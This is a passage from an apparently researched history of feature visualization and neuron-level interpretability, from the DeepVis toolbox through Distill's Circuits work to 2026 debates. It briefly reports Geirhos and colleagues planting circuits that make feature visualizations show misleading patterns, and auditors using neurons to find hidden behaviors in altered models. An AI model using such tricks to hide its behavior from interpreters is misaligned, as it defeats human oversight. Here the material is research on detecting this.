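Summing over positions discards where things are, so two images with the same texture in different places get nearly the same matrix. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between the matrices, summed over all pairs of images. The optimization maximizes this term together with the unit's activation.

For one channel, simple optimization produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the diversity term was added, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved the other way, so "Feature Visualization" concluded that the channel responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs that activate the channel broadly supported this, and one showed a spoon with a color and texture similar to fur. Another channel produced several kinds of balls. A third produced cats, foxes and cars, and the article therefore questioned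 whether single neurons are the right units for understanding a network.

The term needs no photographs, so the images can't inherit a layout from a starting image, as they could in the 2016 method. But pushing the images to differ can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, and it did not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. The authors thought that methods based on real photographs could separate facets more naturally.

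### Credit for blurring, and the missing DeepVis paper

*Feature Visualization* cites four papers that Yosinski coauthored: the fooling paper, the multifaceted paper, and the two on generators. It does not cite the DeepVis paper, which he led. The article's acknowledgments name Andrea Vedaldi and Mike Tyka, who had worked on the same problem, but not Yosinski.

A table of ten earlier works correctly credits the fooling paper, cited as "Nguyen, et al., 2015", with introducing image blurring. The citation may seem to be a mistake for the DeepVis paper, because people mostly remember the fooling paper for its evolved images. But in a supplement to the fooling paper, Nguyen and colleagues describe gradient ascent with "a Gaussian blur with radius 0.3 after every gradient step". They posted the fooling paper in December 2014, six months before the DeepVis paper.

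In the same supplement, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune set to zero all pixels whose norm falls below the 20th percentile. The DeepVis paper later presented this operation, clipping by norm, and blur as two of its "three additional forms of regularization", so they had already tried two of the three. The DeepVis paper added clipping by contribution, a systematic search for good combinations, and much stronger blur. If the radius is the standard deviation in pixels, each blur in the fooling paper leaves a pixel with about 98% of its own value. The setting behind most of the DeepVis images leaves it with about 16%, though the blur is applied only every fourth step. The difference in blur may be why the fooling paper became known for unrecognizable images and the DeepVis paper for recognizable ones.

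"Feature Visualization" says that, of the two approaches to diversity, the clustered starting points "had limited success", while the generators work "very well" but can be "a bit tricky". It acknowledges that learned priors give the most photorealistic images, but cautions that some of the content may come from the prior. The authors did not use a generator for their own images. In March 2018, members of the same group explained that this kept the content of each image "causally linked to the neuron firing".

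A citation proves that the authors knew of a work by the time they published and considered it relevant, but not that they got an idea from it. In its section on diversity, "Feature Visualization" also describes the multifaceted paper, points out its shortcomings and offers an alternative. The word "facet" probably came from that paper too. This is good evidence that Yosinski and his coauthors helped define the problem.

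According to the article's statement of contributions, the solution, preconditioning, came from Mordvintsev, who had discovered in earlier work how much normalizing the gradient's frequencies improves the images, and Olah, who reinterpreted this as a change of coordinates. The statement also credits Mordvintsev with introducing the diversity term and writing the code behind all the experiments. That code grew into Lucid, a library that Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), announcing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, describe as building on the group's DeepDream work. The statement is limited as evidence because it divides credit only among the article's authors, but neither it nor the article's text traces preconditioning to Yosinski's work.

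A missing citation is even weaker evidence about influence than a citation is. Four months later, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert helped write an article that does cite the DeepVis paper.

### The Building Blocks of Interpretability

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combines feature visualization with other methods in interactive displays. Its basic device, the "semantic dictionary", lists the channels active at a given position in a photograph and shows an optimized image for each one instead of a number such as "channel 151". A reader can then see, for example, that the network has detected a floppy ear and a dog's snout. The displays also estimate how much each channel contributed to the final label by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the label's score rises with that activation.

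The article cites four papers that Yosinski coauthored: the DeepVis paper, the fooling paper, *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, and a 2017 paper on comparing the representations inside different networks. The acknowledgments thank him and seven others for "detailed feedback" that greatly strengthened the article. This is the clearest record of direct contact between Yosinski and the Distill group in these years.

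The DeepVis paper is third in the reference list, ahead of the block on feature visualization that begins with Erhan and colleagues. The references appear to follow the order in which the article first cites them, and this early position matches an opening passage that says existing work fails, "with a few exceptions", to combine good abstractions with rich interfaces. The DeepVis paper is very likely one of these exceptions. If so, the article cites it for the toolbox and not for its regularizers.

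The DeepVis toolbox showed a channel's live activation map next to images optimized for that channel, and a semantic dictionary similarly pairs activations with optimized images for many channels at once. But Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues write that their work began with demonstrations Mordvintsev made in 2015, which combined feature visualizations, activations and dimensionality reduction. The toolbox dates from the same year, and they don't say whether Mordvintsev had seen it.

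### The Activation Atlas

A network rarely uses one neuron at a time, so the Distill group also wanted to visualize combinations of neurons. The difficulty was choosing them, since a layer with hundreds of channels allows far too many. The 2017 article had tried random combinations and found them interpretable less often than single neurons. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, chose the combinations that actually occur when the network looks at photographs:

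1. Run one million random ImageNet training images through GoogLeNet.
2. In each image, pick one position at random, away from the edges, and record the activations of all the layer's channels there. This gives one million lists of up to several hundred numbers.
3. Use UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to place the lists on a flat map with similar lists near each other.
4. Draw a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
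5. For each cell, optimize an image whose activations match the average.
6. Label the cell with the class that its activations support most.

In the fifth step, the usual goal would be to maximize the dot product h · v, where v is the cell's average and h is the list of activations that the image produces. But h · v can be large simply because h is long, even if it points in a rather different direction. The team therefore multiplied it by a power of the cosine of the angle between them:

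(h · v) × cosⁿ(h, v)

Suppose v has length 1. An image whose h has length 10 and a cosine of 0.5 with v has a dot product of 5, and one whose h has length 6 and a cosine of 0.8 has a dot product of 4.8. The first image scores higher under the plain goal. With n = 2, the scores become 1.25 and about 3.1, so the second image scores higher because its h is closer to the direction of v.

The result looks like a map. In one middle layer, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs standing on ground, then to bare ground, sand and water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions.

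Carter and colleagues discuss the multifaceted paper by name because it had also arranged activations with t-SNE, averaged groups and optimized an image for each. They write that it gives a broader picture of what a neuron detects "but is still focused on individual neurons". Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune averaged the pixels of photographs and used the result as a starting point for activating one unit, whereas an atlas averages activations and uses that average as the optimization target.

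The article names a closer precedent, Andrej Karpathy's 2014 "CNN codes", which arranged whole photographs on a map by their activations. It describes an atlas as a similar technique that uses feature visualizations instead of photographs, and credits Ian Johnson, a coauthor, with inspiring the idea. It cites the multifaceted paper, the fooling paper and *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, but not the DeepVis paper, and it does not thank Yosinski. The multifaceted paper was therefore a known precedent, but nothing in the record suggests that it was the source of the idea.

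The atlas also led to a new kind of fooling image. The team compared the activations for "grey whale" and "great white shark" and found one for the shark that resembled both a mouth with white teeth and the red stitching of a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the label became "baseball". The team tested ten such patches on 1,000 training images each. The patches produced the intended label in about two in five images, or about half when the team used the best size and corner for each image.

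In the fooling paper, the evolved image for "baseball" also consisted of red stitching on white. An algorithm found that image by searching for any image with a high score, whereas Carter and colleagues predicted the mistake from a picture of what the network detects. But they chose their comparisons by hand, and they say that many pairs of classes yield no such patch.

An atlas shows only combinations that occur in the photographs used to build it, and averaging can hide differences within a cell. The layout also depends on UMAP's settings and the grid size. Two atlases of slightly different networks are hard to compare, so the method is poorly suited to checking whether two networks have learned the same features.

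### Whether the images help people

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimizing images, unlike just collecting photographs, separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it. They gave examples but did not test this claim on other people.

In 2021, Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well such images help people predict what activates a GoogLeNet channel. Participants saw nine images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with images optimized by the 2017 article's method, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs as examples, they were right 92% of the time, and were faster and more confident. The task may favor photographs somewhat, because participants had to judge photographs from the same dataset.

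A second experiment by the same group tested the claim about causes more directly. Participants had to say which of two places in a photograph, when covered by a square, would change the unit's activation more. They were right about 60% of the time without examples and about two thirds of the time with optimized images, and example photographs helped about as much. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues used the first kind of task again, collecting more than 130,000 responses across nine image networks, and found none of the newer networks easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

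In 2023, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that feature visualizations can be made to mislead. They built small circuits into a network that respond differently to photographs and to images under optimization. The altered network treated photographs as before, but its feature visualizations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to its normal behavior. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training leads to such deception. However, they also found that unaltered networks process optimized images very differently from photographs, which is more troubling for everyday use. They also proved mathematically that feature visualizations can't reliably explain a network without further assumptions about how it works.

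For GoogLeNet, the Distill group had examined photographs that activate a neuron to different degrees, as well as optimized images, and had used the diversity term to search for other things the neuron responds to. These checks would expose a circuit like the one Geirhos built, because the photographs and the optimized images would show different things. The DeepVis toolbox had displayed the two side by side in 2015, and Geirhos's experiments give a stronger reason for doing so than there was at the time.

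## Circuits research and mechanistic interpretability, 2020 to 2026

A feature visualization shows what a channel responds to, but not how the network computes that response. In 2018, Chris Olah began looking for that computation in the network's weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), written at OpenAI, proposed studying a network one neuron and one connection at a time, as a biologist studies cells.

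The article opened the Circuits thread, a series for which Distill invited short papers on the inside of neural networks. Most of the work concerned InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, whose roughly 10,000 neurons a group of people could realistically examine one by one. *Zoom In* makes three claims:

- **Features.** The basic units of a network are features. Each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and often a single neuron is enough.
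- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can read the algorithm that a circuit carries out from its weights.
- **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different networks, including networks trained on different tasks.

Olah and his coauthors called all three claims speculative. They also wrote that others had already suggested something like the claims about features and universality, the two that Yosinski's work bears on. The claim about circuits was the newest, and the article's statement of contributions traces it to Olah, Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata.

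### Seven arguments about curves

Many researchers doubted that neurons detect anything meaningful beyond texture. *Zoom In* therefore examines one family of neurons closely, in an early layer called mixed3b. They appear to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. The article gives seven arguments that they really do:

1. **Feature visualization.** Images optimized to excite the neurons contain curves.
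2. **Photographs.** The photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves at the expected orientation, and those that excite it moderately contain less perfect ones.
3. **Drawn curves.** The neurons fire for artificial curves near the right orientation, but not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
4. **Rotation.** As a photograph rotates, one detector stops firing and the detector for the next orientation starts.
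5. **Construction.** The weights from earlier layers form a recognizable method of detecting curves.
6. **Use.** Later neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the detectors as one would expect.
7. **Rebuilding.** The team set all the weights by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

Feature visualization gives evidence about causes, because the optimization adds only what makes the neuron fire more. Photographs show whether another kind of input also excites it. Olah and colleagues considered the two together "already quite a strong argument". But even all seven arguments do not rule out a rare second kind of input that also excites the neurons.

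Feature visualizations also help with the argument from construction. A 5×5 grid of weights connects an early, cruder curve detector to a later one. The positive weights lie along an arc, surrounded by negative or near-zero ones, so the later neuron fires when many short pieces of curve line up. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. A reader can interpret these 25 weights only by knowing what both neurons detect, and feature visualization is one way to find out.

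### Who gets credit in "Zoom In"

Yosinski coauthored five of the article's 44 references: the fooling paper, *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, the multifaceted paper, and two papers on comparing networks. If the references are listed in order of first citation, the fooling paper and *Plug & Play* are cited in an opening passage on visualizations that offered "tantalizing hints and glimpses" of what networks contain. Like the 2017 Distill article, the article does not cite the DeepVis paper. As evidence for meaningful neurons, it cites Bolei Zhou's 2014 object detectors but not the similar face detector in the DeepVis paper.

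The acknowledgments thank Yosinski and Clune, among 40 colleagues and friends, for support and comments. They give separate credit for the visual work, describing everything the team had learned about InceptionV1 as "indebted to Alex Mordvintsev". Olah wrote most of the text, so this is the closest thing to a statement from him about where the research came from. It fits the history of the code and of preconditioning, which both trace back to Mordvintsev.

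### Convergent learning and universality

*Zoom In* introduces its third claim as "Universality (or 'convergent learning')". The term "convergent learning" comes from the title of a paper on comparing networks, with Yixuan Li and Yosinski as joint first authors.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks of nearly the same design as AlexNet from different random starting weights. All four classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. The researchers wanted to know whether the networks had also learned the same features. For unit i in one network and unit j in the same layer of another, they computed the correlation

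c_ij = E[(X_i − μ_i)(Y_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

X_i and Y_j are the two activations, μ and σ are their means and standard deviations, and E is the average over the validation photographs and, in convolutional layers, over positions. A value of 1 means the units rise and fall together perfectly. The team then looked for each unit's closest match in the other network.

Some units had almost perfect counterparts, while others had none. In the first layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Matching units by mutual information instead of correlation gave much the same pairs.

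A unit without a match may still have an equivalent spread over several units. One network might use six units to represent faces while another uses five, leaving one of the six without a match. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Each prediction needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the three later layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand.

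The DeepVis paper had called the later layers "somewhat local" based on individual channels. *Convergent Learning* made that idea measurable, but it could support a mixture of local and slightly distributed codes only in the first two layers. Its results were least conclusive in the layers with the most recognizable detectors.

SVCCA, published in 2017 by Maithra Raghu, Justin Gilmer, Yosinski and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, compares whole layers instead of single units. The method first discards directions in which a layer's activations barely vary. It then finds the pair of weighted combinations of units, one from each layer, that correlate most strongly, then the next best pair, and so on. Mixing a layer's units doesn't change what the method can find, so two layers can count as very similar even if no single unit in one matches a unit in the other. Raghu and colleagues also compared networks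 with themselves at different points in training, and found that the lower layers settle first.

Olah and colleagues called such work "highly suggestive" but inconclusive, because two different features, such as a fur detector and a dog-body detector, can be highly correlated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fur detector fires at 100 of 1,000 positions and the dog detector fires at 80 of those 100 and nowhere else. If each outputs 1 or 0, their correlation is about 0.88, so they would easily count as a match in the 2015 study. To establish universality, *Zoom In* asks researchers to work out what a feature is in each network and then show that the same weights connect it to its neighbors.

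The article did not meet this standard itself. It reported curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, but described this evidence as anecdotal. In a later interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said more confidently that the same features and circuits form across datasets and network designs, and that the circuits are more remarkable.

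Other researchers also took up the question that Li and Yosinski posed. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) cites both *Convergent Learning* and SVCCA. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) cites *Convergent Learning* and the DeepVis paper. This line of influence is clearer than the one through image regularizers because it can be traced through the question, its name and a body of work that cites the original.

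### Multifaceted and polysemantic neurons

*Zoom In* also explains how a network can build a multifaceted neuron. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Over three layers the two pathways inhibit each other, and then both feed into neurons that respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call these neurons "multifaceted", a term Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had used in 2016 for neurons they could study only through images.

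In the article's glossary, a polysemantic feature is a special case of a multifaceted one. A dog-head detector is multifaceted but not polysemantic, because the cases it responds to are related. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is unit 55 of layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The 2017 Distill article had already discussed this neuron. Olah and colleagues concluded from feature visualizations that it responds to whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, not to something they share.

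Li, Yosinski and their coauthors had noticed this kind of neuron in 2015. They wrote that DeepVis and other visualization methods had revealed detectors that fire for both wheels and faces. They suggested matching networks against each other to find out whether these detectors are useful, and so form reliably, or are just imperfect results of training.

Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for circuits research. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. *Zoom In* proposed that these neurons result from superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over several neurons so that it can represent more features than it has neurons. The evidence was a car detector whose signal seemed to spread, in the next layer, into neurons that mainly detect dogs.

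If superposition is common, researchers have to separate the features before they can study them. Many now use sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls the Circuits thread the original project of mechanistic interpretability and applies sparse autoencoders to the network studied in *Zoom In*. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

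### Facets in "Multimodal Neurons"

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned to match images with captions. One of its neurons responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, the team judged 76% interpretable and another 18% polysemantic with interpretable facets. OpenAI's announcement, *Multimodal neurons*, describes CLIP's neurons as extreme examples of "multi-faceted neurons".

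To keep the facets of such a neuron apart, Goh developed faceted feature visualization, which lets the researcher choose a theme, such as faces or text. The team collects images on the theme and trains a simple classifier to tell them from other images by their activations in a lower layer. The optimization then maximizes

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

where g(x) is the list of lower-layer activations for image x, f computes the neuron's activation from that list, and w holds the classifier's weights. The gradient ∇f gives the effect of each lower-layer activation on the neuron, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Suppose there are two lower-layer activations, 3 and 4, which both fit the theme with weight 1, but the neuron's gradient is 0.5 for the first and zero for the second. The added term is then 1.5, whereas without the gradient it would be 7. The gradient thus removes parts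 of the theme that have no effect on the neuron.

An appendix to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* names diverse starting images and a diversity term as earlier approaches to visualizing neurons with several facets. *Feature Visualization* had credited diverse starting images to "Nguyen, Yosinski, and collaborators", and Goh and colleagues list the multifaceted feature visualization paper in their references. Their example of a grocery store detector that responds to both the inside and outside of a store also recalls that paper.

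However, the new method has a different technical origin. According to the article's contributions statement, Olah developed the visualization method with a diversity term, "which Gabe used to create faceted feature visualization". The multifaceted paper therefore gets credit for an earlier attempt and, very likely, for the vocabulary. The article cites two other papers by Yosinski, but again not the DeepVis paper, and thanks Clune but not Yosinski.

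### From the toolbox to feature browsers

With the CLIP work, OpenAI expanded Microscope, a website where anyone can look up individual neurons. For every neuron in one CLIP model, it shows optimized images, the dataset images that activate the neuron most, and texts found by a similar search. Microscope contains only stored results. The DeepVis toolbox had stored the same two kinds of image, but it also had live panels where users could test a guess immediately.

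Browsers for language models show text instead of images. In 2024 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, so the entries in its public catalog are not neurons. They include features for famous people, countries and elements of computer code. According to a comment on the post *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, readers can view 1,000 randomly selected features from each run. Like the published DeepVis images, which covered every unit, a random sample gives a fairer picture than hand-picked examples.

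The resemblance to the toolbox is only weak evidence of influence. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the toolbox, and Zeiler and Fergus had already published the top nine patches for selected units in 2013.

### Searching for text that excites a neuron

Activation maximization is harder with text because language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words and can't be adjusted in small steps along a gradient as pixels can. Goh and colleagues used hill climbing, which tries changes to a text and keeps those that raise the score. For a neuron that responds to shocked faces, one result began with "omg!" and continued in near-nonsense. They picked the published examples from a set of 28. As with early optimized images, parts of the results are recognizable and the rest is hard to interpret.

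Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reversed the order of activation maximization, in which researchers generate an image first and then interpret it, perhaps wrongly. AI agents at the company Goodfire ran experiments on a neuron in a language model and wrote a description of what it does. To test the description, a model used it to write new text that should excite the neuron. Such text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

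### The return to single neurons

This experiment is part of a renewed case for studying neurons directly. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits in language models can be described with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and rejected the main examples in *Zoom In*, which he had coauthored.

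One of them was the cat and car neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. *Zoom In* had used feature visualization to rule out this kind of shared property. If Cammarata is right, the images correctly showed what excites the neuron, but people drew the wrong conclusion about why. It is less obvious how a V shape would explain the neuron's response to cat legs.

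Cammarata also reexamines the car detector that seemed to spread into dog neurons. Superposition requires later neurons to recover the car from those neurons, and Cammarata finds that none do. The last layer of InceptionV1 was messy largely because of the model's architecture. With later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

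For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on the minimum activation counted and the definition of a single job. Many apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's job expands during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Such a neuron is multifaceted in the 2016 sense, but someone who saw only the first and last cases might call it polysemantic.

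The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues supports part of this with interventions. In one model, switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, tested how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the loss within the same rise. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family needed a smaller share of their neurons, 21.5% against 37.9%, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Each neuron may be easy to describe even though larger models use more of them for a single prediction.

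Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, look at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Feature visualization cannot reveal that unrelated inputs have the same effect on the output, because it searches only for inputs. *Zoom In* had already considered outputs in its argument from how neurons are used.

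In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in altered models.

The case for neurons has not persuaded everyone. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still assumed in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that neurons are polysemantic. Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile moved away from trying to decompose models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities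 update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

Yosinski's work has a small place in this debate. Tigges and colleagues cite "Nguyen et al., 2016" alongside *Zoom In* for the observation that neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. This is most likely the multifaceted paper, and Yosinski coauthored all of Nguyen's 2016 papers discussed in this history. Tigges and colleagues also list early work on interpretable neurons, including Zeiler and Fergus and the 2017 Distill article but not the DeepVis paper. Cammarata takes the evidence he wants to overturn from *Zoom In* and two 2023 papers, and Shone and Dunlap begin their account of why researchers gave up on neurons with *Zoom In*. Yosinski is not an author of any of these papers.
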